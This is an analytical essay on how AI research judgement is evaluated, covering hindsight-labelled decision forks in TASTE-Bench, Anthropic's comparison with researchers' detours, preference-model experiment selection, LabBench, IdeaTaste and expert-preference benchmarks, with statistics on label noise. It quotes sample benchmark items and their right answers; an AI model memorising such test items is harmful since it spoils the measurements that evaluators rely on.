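TasteVal keeps the coding agent the same and changes who makes the decisions. Zhang and colleagues did something similar with their robot-navigation loop, but changed only whose preferences guided it. Their program, kkanbu, stores one researcher's values, opinions and habits of reasoning, and answers questions as that researcher might. Agents in one version of the loop consulted kkanbu whenever they had to choose a direction, while the same agents in the other version made those choices themselves from the project's written instructions.

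The version with kkanbu ran 45 experiments and the version without it ran 34. Both refuted roughly three quarters of their hypotheses, and neither drifted as the team's earlier loop had. The version without kkanbu even recorded an improvement of 2.6 points as a failure, because its prediction card required 3. These cards and the other fixed rules were evidently enough to prevent drift in this project.

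Final scores did not show a clear benefit from kkanbu. The score is the robot's success rate in getting past obstacles, weighted toward crowded courses. The highest-scoring trained controller, at 90.96, came from the version without kkanbu. The version with kkanbu produced the highest overall score, 92.43, by adding a filter that changes a finished controller's commands when a collision looks likely. But Zhang and colleagues picked the filter's setting from five options using the same courses that determined the score, so part of the lead may be luck.

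Using kkanbu changed which kinds of experiments the loop ran. Five experiments with kkanbu adjusted the robot's behaviour after training, and none of the 34 without it did. Using kkanbu also carried lessons from one line of research to another. Without it, the loop discovered separately in seven lines of research that the robot's teacher, a path-planning program, never stepped sideways in about 8.65 million recorded moments. The loop acted on this only after the seventh discovery, when it generated new demonstrations in one of those lines and produced the 90.96 result.

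The best scores alone suggest that the researcher's judgement made no difference. Measuring compute might have revealed one, since rediscovering the same fault seven times uses GPU time. Zhang and colleagues can't make that comparison, because a different researcher ran each version on a different computing queue, and the number of experiments depended partly on that. Some of Kkanbu's favourite ideas also led to the failures that used the most compute, and its hypotheses were right no more often than those of the agents working without it.

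## Judging a decision by what happened afterwards

A final score or a total of GPU-hours describes a whole run. To grade a single choice within a run, an evaluator can use the records of finished runs, which already contain the consequences. The evaluator finds a point where two directions were open (a decision fork), hides everything that came later, and asks a model which direction it would take. The model gets credit if it picks the direction that did better in the records. A mark of right or wrong that depends on what happened afterwards is called a hindsight label.

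Judging a decision by its outcome doesn't require expert grading, and laboratories already have the records because their agents often make several attempts at the same task. But this method risks outcome bias, since a poor decision that turned out well by luck can be labelled good.

### How TASTE-Bench finds its forks

*The Tasteful Agent* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used this method to build TASTE-Bench, a set of 502 questions unrelated to TasteVal. Of these, 390 came from 2,677 attempts by GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 at coding tasks from SWE-bench Pro. The other 112 came from 1,132 runs by older models, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on machine-learning research tasks.

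A parallel fork comes from two attempts at the same task, one better than the other, that made different choices at comparable points. In one example, the agent has to repair a language model with damaged embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens. Replacing them with random numbers has made things worse. The agent notices that the damaged embeddings are about half as large as those of an intact smaller model. It can either retrain the embeddings or multiply them all by various factors and keep the best factor. Retraining is the right answer because, in the recorded runs, it brought the loss down from about 10.5 to 7.38, while rescaling reached only 10.15.

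A detour fork comes from a single run in which the agent tried one direction, failed, and then succeeded with another. The question shows the run up to just before the agent's mistake. For example, one agent was looking for a formula for a column of numbers, Y. It had worked out that Y was close to 1/X4 and that the remainder depended on X3. It tried to fit the remainder with a straight line, which failed, then tried standard functions and found that Y = 1/X4 + cos(X3). A model passes if it would have tried the standard functions first.

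The labelling rule is short. If Eᵢ is the evidence that direction i eventually produced, and U turns that evidence into a score, the label is

y = argmax U(Eᵢ), for i = 1, 2

Pan and colleagues define good taste as picking the direction with the higher *expected* score, given what was known when the choice was made. They estimate each direction's expected score from a single recorded result, so the direction that scored higher in the records counts as the right answer.

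Many models change their answer when the two options swap places, so each model gets every question in both orders and earns credit only if it answers correctly both times. Guessing at random each time scores 25% on average, and always picking the first option scores zero.

### What the models got right

When engineering and research count equally, GPT-5.6 Sol scored highest, at 59.7%, and GPT-5.5 scored 59.5%. On the research questions alone, Claude Opus 5 led with 64.3%, two questions more than Sol.

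To find out why some forks were harder, Pan and colleagues had GPT-5.5 sort the questions by how far ahead someone at the fork would need to see. The table gives the average accuracy of all 14 models.

| What would settle the question | Questions | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A decisive fact already in the record | 158 | 62.3% |
| Several hints in the record, taken together | 219 | 42.9% |
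| The first observation after the fork | 56 | 31.5% |
| A completed check or further work | 69 | 21.0% |

GPT-5.5 knew the right answers when it sorted the questions, so some of the "hints" may be obvious only in hindsight.

Sol, the best model, probably chose the losing direction in both orders on most of the 69 hardest questions, although the 21.0% in the last row looks like guessing. It answered 15 of them correctly in both orders. If it had been guessing, it would also have been wrong in both orders on about 15, and would have changed its answer on the other 39. But it changed its answer on only 54 questions in the whole benchmark.

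How Pan and colleagues found the forks may explain this. Every detour fork is a place where an AI agent took the losing direction, and 45 of the 69 hardest questions are detours. Other models trained in similar ways will probably tend to make the same mistakes, or the same sensible choices that happened to fail.

More reasoning made no difference to Sol, which got 56.2% of all the questions right at its lowest reasoning setting and 56.0% at its highest. The smaller GPT-5.6 Luna rose from 43.4% to 45.6% overall, which could easily be chance, but it improved from 43.8% to 54.5% on the research questions. Pan and colleagues suggest that reasoning doesn't help when the deciding evidence lies in the future. Longer reasoning did seem to help in TasteVal, where the model could use it to design a better experiment instead of choosing between two that someone else had described.

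TASTE-Bench may also measure something that ordinary coding tests miss. Across 11 models, its scores had a correlation of 0.63 with SWE-bench Verified scores. With so few models, the 95% interval runs from 0.04 to 0.89, so the two sets of scores could be almost unrelated or strongly related.

### When the better choice loses

Suppose an agent working on the bird-identification program can either correct the cropping or switch to a larger network. Correcting the cropping leads to success in 60% of runs, and switching to the larger network leads to success in 40%. The evaluator has one run of each.

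Only the cropping run succeeds in 36% of such pairs (0.6 × 0.6), and only the network run succeeds in 16% (0.4 × 0.4). In the other 48%, both succeed or both fail, so the evaluator discards the pair. The label is wrong in 16 of every 52 remaining pairs, or 31%, so a model that always picked the better direction would score 69%.

| Success rate, better direction | Success rate, worse direction | Pairs with a clear winner | Wrong labels among them |
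|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20% | 74% | 3% |
| 80% | 40% | 56% | 14% |
| 60% | 40% | 52% | 31% |
| 52% | 48% | 50% | 46% |

Half of the pairs have a clear winner even when the two directions are almost equally good. Keeping only the pairs with a clear winner therefore does little to remove the close decisions, and the labels for these are nearly random.

Real agents vary enough between runs for this to matter. *ReFold* (2026) reports seven configurations of an agent, each run twice on the same 50 tasks. In six of the seven, two to seven tasks succeeded on the first run and failed on the second, and a similar number did the reverse, although the agent had not changed. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) traces one such reversal to a tiny early difference in wording, which led to a different first action. Eventually one run found the bug while the other patched the wrong place.

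Pan and colleagues instructed GPT-5.6 Sol, which wrote the questions, to reject a fork if a typo, a crash or luck explained the result, and to quote evidence linking each decision to its outcome. This should catch obvious accidents. But Sol had access to the outcomes, and it is usually possible to find a plausible reason for a known result. Sol also ranked first on the benchmark it helped to write.

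Another weakness of parallel forks is that the two attempts didn't start from the same state. Each had reached its decision by its own route, and the question includes only the winning attempt's route. If the winning attempt had already done something useful that the other had not, the label counts the resulting difference as an effect of the decision.

An evaluator with enough computing power can fix both problems by restoring the exact state at the fork and continuing many times. *What Makes a Good Move?* (2026) does this for agents that play games. After each possible action, the same fixed model plays on K times, and the value of the action is the average gain in score:

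Q̂(a) = (1/K) Σ Gₖ

Here Gₖ is the gain in the k-th continuation. In the bird example, running ten continuations of each direction would cut the share of wrong labels from 31% to 14%. If each continuation took 24 GPU-hours, a single question would use 480 GPU-hours.

*Davinci-Tool* (2026) describes a version for tool-using agents that needs fewer runs. It also restores the state, but runs each alternative only once, with the model set to always pick its most likely next word. This removes the deliberate randomness after the fork, but some randomness remains, since *ReFold*'s repeated runs diverged at the same setting.

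Even a perfect average would apply only to the agent that continues from the fork. *Agents' Last Doubt* (2026) points out that this agent can recover from a poor step later, which makes the step look less harmful than it was. An ambitious direction can also look worse than it was if the agent is too weak to carry it out. TASTE-Bench's research labels depend on what models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet achieved. A model from late 2026 might choose the harder direction because it could carry out the work, and would be marked wrong.

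### The forks that never became questions

Sol considered 4,657 possible forks and kept 1,809. Four other models then tried to answer each question from the wording of the two options alone. Pan and colleagues dropped a question if all four got it right, because answering it didn't require understanding the project. This left 729 questions. The same four models then read the full record, including the results, and a question stayed only if all four agreed with its label. The benchmark contains the remaining 502 questions, 10.8% of the forks Sol considered.

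The check on wording is sensible, but it makes the headline score hard to interpret. On the parallel engineering questions, the four models' guesses were correct 76% to 86% of the time before the check, but only 35% to 64% of the time on the questions that remained at the end. Much of the benchmark's difficulty therefore comes from removing questions that were easy to guess, and Sol's 59.7% does not estimate how often it would choose well in a real project.

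The check against the full record removes a different kind of fork. In one discarded example, an agent had to fool an image classifier by changing as few pixels as possible in each of 1,000 pictures. A combination of several attacks had worked on 80% of a sample, with three pixels changed on average, while a simpler one-pixel attack had worked on 43%. On that evidence, the combination was the natural choice. But the agent that chose it ran out of time, so the hindsight label favoured the one-pixel attack, although the task hadn't mentioned a time limit.

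Pan and colleagues were right to drop this question from a benchmark in which one option has to be correct. But they could not rely on the check to find every such case. They showed the four models the scores and asked which option had produced the better outcome, so a question in which a reasonable choice lost through bad luck would normally pass.

Decisions with two defensible options seem to be common. In *SWE-Trail*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) looked at 43 coding issues that an agent had solved in some attempts but not in others. For each issue, they had two models examine the first decision that differed between a successful attempt and a similar failed one. GPT-5.6 Sol judged the attempts comparable and both decisions reasonable in 26 cases, and GLM-5.1 did so in 31, though both models did so in only 20. By either model's count, the agent's choice in the failed attempt was usually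 one that a competent programmer could defend.

TASTE-Bench's instructions tell the model that exactly one option is better, so a model that finds both acceptable must still pick one. It also can't suggest a quick test. GPT-5.5 classified more than a fifth of the questions as ones that a single observation or a short local check would settle. A careful researcher would run that check before choosing, but the benchmark gives credit for guessing its result.

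### What the human reviewers confirmed

To test the labels, Pan and colleagues gave two reviewers 100 questions, 30 of which the filters had rejected. For each question, each reviewer chose a direction, read a summary of what had happened, and then said which decision had been better. In 28 of the 200 final judgements, the reviewer expressed no clear preference, for instance because the choice did not explain the result. Of the other 172, 170 (98.8%) matched the label.

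The agreement is 85% as a share of all 200 judgements. Both figures are good evidence that the labels match the records, but not that the winning direction was the better choice at the time, because the reviewers already knew which one had won. The answers they gave before reading the outcome would be better evidence on that question, but Pan and colleagues calculated agreement only from the later answers. Sol's score would look about as good as an expert's if the reviewers had picked the winner 60% of the time in their first answers, but poor if they had picked it 90% of the time.

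An experiment by Pan and colleagues provides better support for the labels. On 41 coding tasks, they told a small model, Qwen3.6-27B, which direction to take and which to avoid at each known fork, and its success rate rose from 14.6% to 39.0%. When the advice came from a copy of the same model trained on forks from other tasks, the rate was 33.7%. So the labels contain something useful, and some of it carries over to new tasks. It is less clear how much of the gain comes from better decisions. The advice described trouble spots from earlier attempts at the same tasks, which could help a coder whichever direction it recommended, and the experiment didn't test reversed recommendations. All the tasks were engineering tasks.

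Designers can also avoid luck altogether by setting the right answer in advance. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) tests agents on data-analysis projects with several stages, and includes 40 pairs of decision points. Both versions in a pair put the agent at the same stage, but planted data make it right to carry on in one version and wrong in the other. No agent chose correctly in both versions for more than seven pairs, mostly because the agents carried on even when it was wrong to do so.

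### Claude's suggestions at researchers' wrong turns

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, applies hindsight to human decisions. The company searched its researchers' Claude Code sessions from January to March 2026 for open-ended investigations, such as finding out why a training run kept crashing. It picked 129 moments when the researcher took a detour before getting back on track. Various Claude models read the session up to that point and proposed a next step. Another Claude, which could see how the session ended, then judged whether the model or the researcher had chosen the better step.

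Claude Opus 4.5, the company's best model in November 2025, beat the researcher 51% of the time. Mythos Preview, from April 2026, did so 64% of the time.

The test used moments when the researcher's next move had been weak, so it does not show that models have overtaken researchers. Anthropic says that the comparison is not like for like. When it repeated the test on 127 moments at which the researcher's next move had been strong, the models had the better suggestion only about 20% of the time.

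Suppose that research sessions contained only these two kinds of moment, and that a model won 64% of the detours and 20% of the rest. If one moment in ten was a detour, the model would have the better suggestion 24% of the time overall. It would reach 50% only if researchers took a detour at more than two thirds of the moments. (The 20% describes the models as a group, so Mythos Preview may do somewhat better.)

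Mistakes are also partly bad luck, so people tend to do better on a second try. *Knowledge in the Harness, Reliability in the Weights* (2026) measured this effect in an AI agent. On tasks selected because the agent had failed at them, its success rate rose from 46.4% to 50.8% when it simply tried again. On tasks it had always solved, the rate fell from 100% to 92.9%. The researchers at Anthropic might likewise have avoided many of their detours if they had faced the same decisions a second time. It would be fairer to ask a second researcher, who also hasn't seen the outcome, to propose a next step at the same 129 points.

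The judge's hindsight probably widened the gap between the two results. It was judging with the knowledge that the researcher's direction had led to a detour in one set of moments and had worked out in the other, which would raise the models' 64% and lower their 20%. The 20% on the strong moves rules out a judge that always prefers another Claude's ideas. But nobody carried out the models' suggestions, so the judge had to predict what would have followed from them. A parallel fork in TASTE-Bench, by contrast, has a recorded result for both directions.

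The improvement over time is more convincing because every model was tested on the same moments, so the choice of moments can't explain why Mythos Preview won about 17 more of them than Opus 4.5. Mythos Preview may be better at choosing next steps or at writing suggestions that a Claude judge rates highly, and Anthropic treats the result only as an early signal.

### Using the predictions to run experiments

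An evaluator can check predictions against old records, and can also let an agent act on those predictions to see whether it does better work. Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026) did both in *AI Research Preference Models*. An agent can write many more programs than it can train, so they added a language model that compares the candidate programs and picks which one to run.

Foster and colleagues first tested the idea on 1,000 pairs of programs from earlier runs, with both programs in a pair modified from the same parent. The right answer was the program that led to the higher hidden-test score, either itself or through later versions built on it. This gives credit to a program that starts badly but is easy to improve. They dropped pairs whose scores were almost equal.

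They also acknowledge a bias in these labels. The agent in the earlier runs preferred to build on programs that scored well early, so those programs usually had more descendants and therefore more chances of a high score, as with the best of 60 useless changes. A program with a weaker first result might have done just as well if the agent had built on it as often.

Given the plans, the code and the earlier results, single models picked the right program 65% to 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Longer reasoning improved accuracy, unlike in TASTE-Bench. Small pilot experiments, which TASTE-Bench doesn't allow, helped far more. Accuracy was 78.5% with five minutes to try out simplified versions of the programs, and 84.0% with four hours.

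Foster and colleagues then tested the system on 20 research tasks, with ten 24-hour runs on each. At each step, the agent wrote 15 candidates and ran one. On a scale where 1 matches the best published result, picking at random scored 0.684, picking by reasoning alone 0.711, and picking with five-minute pilots 0.729, even though the pilots used up part of the 24 hours. They also ran all 15 candidates at every step and kept the one with the best validation score, without counting the extra time. This scored 0.748, so the pilots achieved about 70% of the improvement over random picking that came from knowing every candidate's immediate score.

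Both versions reached the random picker's final score after about 15 hours. However, the evidence for a real improvement is only just strong enough. A guided run had about a 59% chance of beating an unguided one on a randomly chosen task, but the 95% intervals start just above the 50% expected by chance, at 50.7% without pilots and 50.2% with them.

This experiment depends much less on the luck of any one fork, because bad labels could not have made 200 new runs score higher. But it tests a narrower kind of choice than those in Anthropic's research sessions. All 15 candidates were programs for the same task with the same metric, and the agent never had to decide whether to stop improving the score and investigate a strange result.

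## Agreement with human choices: laboratory records, later papers and expert preferences

Foster and colleagues could label their programs because each program had a score. Most research decisions never get one, since nobody runs the experiment that the team passed over. But the records usually contain what somebody chose, so an evaluator can treat that as the correct answer and check whether an agent with the same information would have made the same choice.

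The premise is that a good plan is one that competent people chose, or would choose if asked. This avoids one fault of hindsight labels, because a sensible decision still counts as correct even if it turned out badly. But any person's choice is only one of the acceptable options, so an answer key copied from one researcher's notebook would mark other defensible choices wrong.

Evaluators have taken human choices from a single laboratory's records, from papers a field later published, and from experts who said which of two proposals they preferred.

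### Twenty decisions from laboratory records

*LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026), from the company Gamow Labs, is a set of 20 tasks from real laboratory work in drug discovery and genomics. To make each task, Reilly and colleagues found a decision in a lab's archive, gathered the records that existed at the time, and withheld the lab's interpretation and decision. The agent reads the records and must commit to an answer. Its score is the share of 20 to 22 yes-or-no criteria that its answer meets. These criteria depend on what the lab decided.

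Five agents tried each task once. GPT-6 Astra passed 40.8% of the criteria and Claude Opus 5.5 passed 40.5%, while the other three passed between 18% and 30%. The top two are effectively tied, but Astra took a median of 5 minutes per task and Opus took 35.

The agents were much better at interpreting old experiments than at choosing new ones. They passed 47% of the criteria that involved identifying something, such as what a measurement represented, but only 21% of those that required them to choose, commit or rank. No agent passed any of the 13 criteria about which experiment should come first. On the 70 criteria that tested experimental design, Opus had the highest pass rate, at 9%. Astra passed 3% of these, but nearly half of the other 336.

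One task can contain several criteria that depend on the same choice, so those 13 failures are not independent pieces of evidence. The sample of decisions is also small. Tasks in which the agent mainly designs something account for only 61 criteria, which means three tasks at 20 or more criteria each.

### Poor choices or a narrow key?

Reilly and colleagues suspected that some criteria might be unreasonable, so they took five central decisions that every agent had got wrong and added one sentence to each task. Each sentence pointed Astra towards evidence it already had, without giving the answer. Astra then made the lab's choice in all five. They ran each task only once with the added sentence, so some changes could be luck, but probably not all five. Reilly and colleagues conclude that the models have enough biological knowledge but don't reliably use it.

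That explanation fits one of the five tasks well. The lab was choosing how long to treat DNA with a cutting enzyme, and how much of the enzyme to use. It picked a condition that gave fragments of about 210 base pairs and few large ones. All five agents preferred a condition with a typical length of 238 base pairs, although its trace had a broad shoulder of uncut DNA. The added sentence told Astra to consider the whole distribution of sizes, and it switched to the lab's condition. The agents had apparently looked at the peak and ignored the rest of the trace, which is a mistake by most standards. (Astra's total score rose by only one criterion out of 20, so making the right choice did little for the rest of its answer.)

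Another of the five is harder to call a mistake. A laboratory had four treatments that kill cells, and one of them strongly activated a signalling pathway called NF-κB within 15 minutes. Nobody had tested whether the pathway caused the cells to die. The task asked for the next two experiments, and four of the five agents designed the NF-κB test but ranked it second. With the added sentence "Rank first the experiment that could tell a cause from a bystander," Astra's score rose from 4 to 15 out of 20.

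That sentence draws attention to evidence, but it also tells the agent which goal the lab put first. As the failed training run showed, the best experiment can change with the goal even when everyone has the same beliefs. Also, a lab that planned to run both experiments would have lost perhaps a few weeks by running them in the agents' order, or nothing if it could run them at the same time, so a score of 4 out of 20 greatly exaggerates the loss.

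No agent passed 182 of the criteria (45%), and the share rises to 64% among the criteria about choosing. These failures could support either explanation. Agents with similar training may well share a weakness, but they would also all fail an arbitrary criterion. Biologists reviewed every task, which should have removed factual errors, but a reviewer who confirms that the lab's decision was sensible hasn't shown that every other decision was worse. A fairer test of the answer key would be to give the same records to biologists from other laboratories and count how often they make the lab's choice.

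Laboratories also make decisions for reasons that aren't in the records, such as which reagents are in the freezer or who is on holiday, and some of their decisions are wrong. If an answer key had been copied from the sessions that Anthropic searched, every detour its researchers took would have counted as correct. Benchling's *Can LLMs work in the wet lab?* reports that when the company turned laboratory data into tests, it had to learn, among other things, to separate a lab's idiosyncratic decisions from sound scientific reasoning.

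Gamow Labs has a commercial interest in the result. In its announcement of LabBench, the company offers to produce more such tasks for partners, and a test that the best models mostly fail helps advertise them. The company also reworked any task that a trial agent passed too easily. This is common practice, but 41% is therefore not an estimate of how often an agent would agree with a lab over an ordinary month of decisions.

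### Comparing proposals with what a field published

Published papers record far more human choices than one company's archive. EXP-Bench, from 2025, took 461 tasks from 51 AI papers and compared each agent's design, code and conclusions with those in the paper. Agents of that time got a complete experiment right in about 0.5% of attempts, a figure now only of historical interest. The method had the same weakness as LabBench's, because a paper describes the design its authors used and not the others that would have answered the question.

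*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compares research proposals with the later work of an entire field instead of a single paper. The researchers collected the literature of four areas of AI research up to the end of 2025 and had six models write more than 90,000 proposals from it in total. They then compared the proposals with the papers published in those areas between January and August 2026. The number of papers per area ranged from 1,136 for automated research to 5,188 for machine-learning systems.

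A language model first reduces each paper and each proposal to five parts: the type of contribution, the problem, the motivation, the approach and the research plan. For every 2026 paper, the evaluator finds the five most similar proposals, and a model judge decides which parts of the paper at least one of them shares. Rarer matches count for more. If a fraction p of human papers share part i with another human paper, the weight of that part is

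wᵢ = −log₂ pᵢ

In machine-learning systems, 28% of papers share their problem with a similar paper and 4% share their approach, so the problem has a weight of about 1.8 and the approach about 4.6. The final score is the weighted share of the human papers' parts that the proposals cover.

Zhong and colleagues found that human papers scored only about 12% when compared with one another. The models' proposals averaged roughly 2%, which is 18% of the human score. The comparison slightly favours the humans, because a paper has thousands of other papers to match, whereas most sets of proposals contained 300. So they enlarged the sets for two models to the size of the human literature. The scores rose a little, then levelled off far below the human score.

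Most of the shortfall was in how to solve a problem. One 2026 paper deals with large models that use only a few of their parts, called experts, for each word, and lose time fetching experts that aren't in memory. The paper retrains the component that picks the experts so that it reuses recent ones. One proposal from a model under evaluation did the same. Another proposal from that model left the network unchanged and instead predicted which experts a prompt would need, so that they could be fetched early. Both are reasonable, and a laboratory might want to try both, but only the retraining proposal counts as a match on approach.

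### The good idea that nobody pursued

An original proposal loses no points in IdeaTaste, but it takes up one of the 300 places and adds nothing to the idea score, because it covers no part of any human paper. A set of 300 excellent proposals on neglected problems would score close to zero. Even a good experiment that several groups ran may be missing from the literature, since negative results often go unpublished. A team that spends 24 hours showing that its splitting code is sound, for example, won't write a paper about it.

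Zhong and colleagues recognised this problem and tested whether the unmatched proposals were overlooked opportunities. Eleven reviewers assessed 192 documents without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. The documents were split equally between papers and proposals, and half of each group had a counterpart in the other. The table gives the average scores out of 100.

| Document | Overall rating | Expected success |
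|---|---|---|
| Paper that matched a proposal | 50.0 | 69.0 |
| Paper that matched none | 49.0 | 72.4 |
| Proposal that matched a paper | 39.2 | 54.2 |
| Proposal that matched none | 37.9 | 46.6 |

Zhong and colleagues infer that the unmatched proposals are weaker directions rather than missed opportunities. Reviewers rated their chance of success about eight points lower than that of the matched proposals, but the overall ratings differ by little more than one point, which gives almost no reason to treat a match as a sign of quality. A published paper also has an advantage on expected success, because its authors could drop or revise ideas that failed, while a proposal has not yet been tested. The reviewers were also not entirely blind in practice, since they labelled 86% of the proposals as AI-written, compared with 39% of the papers.

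The comparison between models is stronger evidence against the premise. Llama 4 Scout, released in April 2025, matched the most human ideas but received by far the lowest rating from the reviewers, 22.5. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had the highest rating of any model, 46.9, and scored higher than the human papers on soundness, presentation and contribution. Yet in the field of machine-learning systems, its proposals addressed the same problem as only 1% to 2% of the papers, compared with 7% to 12% for Llama's. One possible reason is that vague proposals overlap with more papers than specific ones do.

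These scores may be better understood as measures of forecasting skill. *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (2026), which makes a similar comparison with later papers across 52 topics, also calls this forecasting. The skill would be useful to a funder who wants to know where a field is heading, but it differs from judging what the field should study, and a researcher with unusually good judgement might be bad at it.

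An evaluator can also compare the mix of ideas without requiring each proposal to match a paper. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) sorts ideas by the kind of gap they address and the kind of contribution they make, and finds that the models' ideas cover a much narrower range than human ones. This comparison is easier to interpret than matching individual papers, because a single original idea can't hurt a model's result. A narrow range is a problem for a laboratory that runs many copies of one agent, even if each idea is sound.

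### Citations as the key

If every published paper counts equally, a system gets as much credit for matching a forgotten paper as for matching an important one. *HindSight* (Jiang, 2026) addresses this by matching a system's ideas to papers from the following 30 months and scoring the ideas by those papers' citations and publication venues.

*TastyBench* (Mahajan, Yilin and yix, 2025) also relies on citations, but uses papers that already exist. Its starting point was 200 papers from the first three months of 2024. The key ranks papers by how fast they gathered citations:

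V(t) = dC/dt

C is the total number of citations at time t, and the speed is the slope of a straight line through the counts. Before anyone carries out the approach, a model is given it and has to predict whether it will be useful. The post's other title, *LLMs Don't Have Superhuman Research Taste*, gives its conclusion.

Citation speed is an attractive measure because it needs no experts, and it probably partly reflects how much a paper helped other researchers. *TastyBench* notes that it favours practical improvements that many people can adopt quickly. Suppose one paper makes training 5% cheaper and collects ten citations a month, while another shows that a popular safety test doesn't work and collects two. In the answer key, the first is the better choice. Ideas that nobody pursued are at an even greater disadvantage than in IdeaTaste, because they have no paper and so cannot be in the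 test.

### Asking experts which proposal they prefer

Experts can judge ideas that nobody has pursued, so asking them directly removes that problem. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) uses researchers' preferences between proposals for AI safety experiments as its answer key. It is unrelated to TasteVal and to the decision forks of TASTE-Bench.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, three for each of 45 questions. One question was what research could help a team anticipate attacks it hadn't designed tests for. Baig and colleagues recruited ten safety researchers with between six months and four years of experience, and assigned four of them to each question. Each researcher scored the proposals from 1 to 5 alone, discussed disagreements with a partner, and then revised the scores. The timetable allowed about six minutes per proposal for individual scoring and four for discussion.

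Partners who discuss proposals may agree only because one persuaded the other, so Baig and colleagues compared each researcher's preferences with those of the two researchers in the other pair. The table shows how often researchers from different pairs preferred the same one of two proposals for the same question. Guessing would give 50% agreement.

| Researcher's confidence | Before discussion | After discussion |
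|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All | 53% | 49% |

Overall agreement fell slightly after discussion. It rose only where the researcher felt strongly confident afterwards, which was true of 65 of the 353 preferences. When Baig and colleagues also required a gap of at least two points between the scores, agreement rose to 83%, but only 18 pairs of proposals remained.

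To get more pairs, they also compared proposals written for different questions. The finished benchmark has 92 pairs made from 50 proposals. The label for each pair comes from one researcher, who was strongly confident and scored the two proposals at least two points apart. Other researchers agree with the labels an estimated 77% of the time.

Baig and colleagues also recorded the discussions and sorted the causes of disagreement. Misreading, confusing text and uncertainty about the question accounted for 28%, and one researcher's ignorance of earlier work for another 9%. Better writing and more time would presumably remove many of these. But 23% arose because the researchers had different expectations, for example about whether a technique would work in new settings, and 21% because they gave different weights to importance, tractability and novelty. More careful reading won't resolve these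 disagreements, because they concern the beliefs and goals that someone has to specify before the theory of experimental design can rank anything.

### What 60% means when experts agree 77% of the time

Claude Fable 5 scored highest of the 19 models that Baig and colleagues tested, at 60%. It would be wrong to read this as if the model had failed on 40% of the decisions, because a typical researcher would also "fail" on 23%. The useful comparison is with guessing at one end and a researcher at the other:

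(60 − 50) / (77 − 50) = 0.37

So Fable 5 got a little over a third of the way from guessing to a researcher's level of agreement.

The reason the researchers disagree affects what this implies about its judgement. Suppose first that one proposal in every pair is better, and that each researcher independently picks it with the same probability. Two researchers agree if both are right or both are wrong. To agree 77% of the time, each must be right 87% of the time (0.87² + 0.13² ≈ 0.77). A perfect judge would then score 87%, because 13% of the labels would be wrong.

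Suppose instead that every researcher agrees on 54% of the pairs and that the rest are toss-ups. They would again agree 77% of the time (54% plus half of the remaining 46%). In this case nobody can reliably score above 77%, however good their judgement.

| Score on the benchmark | Picks the better proposal, if all pairs are equally hard | Right on the clear pairs, if the rest are toss-ups |
|---|---|---|
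| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 64% | 69% |
| 77% | 87% | 100% |

The highest score a model could get through good judgement is probably between 77% and 87%. A model that consistently scored 95% would have learned to predict these particular researchers' choices, including their mistakes.

The 77% is an estimate, because often no single outside researcher had scored both proposals in a pair. Baig and colleagues therefore took one researcher's score for each proposal and compared the two. When they used only the 50 pairs in which another researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%, which would put Fable 5 less than a third of the way to a researcher's level.

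A larger problem is that there are only 92 pairs, so each model's score has a margin of about 10 points either way. Fable 5's true score could be anywhere from chance to most of the way to a researcher's. It was also the top scorer of 19 models, and if all 19 had guessed, the best score would still have averaged about 60%. Fable 5's result is somewhat better evidence than a lucky top score, because Baig and colleagues averaged over several versions of each question and because the model improved from 48% to 60% when it reasoned for longer. It also improved by a similar amount when it scored one proposal at a time, and no other model improved in both formats.

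In Sarah Wang's November 2026 rerun, two newer models scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it, which makes Fable 5's score look less like the start of a trend. The below-chance score could be bad luck on 92 pairs, or it could mean that the model has consistent preferences that differ from the researchers'. The benchmark can't measure whose preferences are better.

The original results give some evidence that models are less accurate when both proposals answer the same question. Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. Its overall score of 60% implies that it was right on only about four of the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same question. Baig and colleagues found that models paid too much attention to how well a proposal answered its question, although the instructions told them not to. When the question was hidden, the models'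 accuracy on those 18 pairs rose by 17 percentage points. It is unfortunate that these pairs are the rarest in the benchmark and show the most obvious distortion, because research agents constantly choose between ways of answering the same question.

### The decisions that the filters remove

There were 979 pairs of proposals that a strongly confident researcher had scored differently. Requiring the two-point gap reduced these to 166, and limiting how often any proposal could appear reduced them to 92. Without the limit, one proposal would have been in 40 of the 166 pairs.

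The filters make the labels more reliable, but they remove the close decisions. Suppose a laboratory's experts agree on 20 of 100 choices and split on the other 80. A benchmark made from the 20 can show whether an agent avoids obvious errors, but not how well it handles the 80 choices the experts disagreed about.

For many of those 80 choices, both options are in the acceptable set, and it may not matter much which one the agent takes. An evaluator might still want to know whether the agent recognises that a decision is close. TASTE nearly measures this, because the models give a probability that each proposal will win. Baig and colleagues convert the probabilities into a simple preference, but an evaluator could keep the pairs on which researchers split and check whether the model's probabilities were close to 50%.

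Filtering for agreement also removes cases where one expert knew something the others didn't. If three researchers like a proposal but a fourth remembers that someone tried it two years ago without success, the fourth's judgment is the one to trust. The filter will discard that pair, or keep it with the wrong label if the fourth researcher's score isn't counted.

Baig and colleagues found that models agreed with the labels less often than researchers did, on pairs chosen because a researcher was sure of the answer. But the researchers, unlike the models, had discussed the proposals with a colleague before giving the scores used in the comparison.

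### Better designs, but not better questions

A single preference combines opinions about the problem with opinions about the plan. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) asked about the two separately. Their benchmark, SnyderBench, is named after Jim Snyder, a leading scholar of American politics and Hall's former adviser. They gave 19 OpenAI and Anthropic models summaries of 22 of Snyder's papers as examples of good taste and had each model write 15 proposals for studies of cause and effect in American politics.

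Language models and doctoral students then compared each proposal with a condensed version of one of Snyder's papers, without knowing which was which. They judged which study's design would answer its question more convincingly and which study would teach them more about something important.

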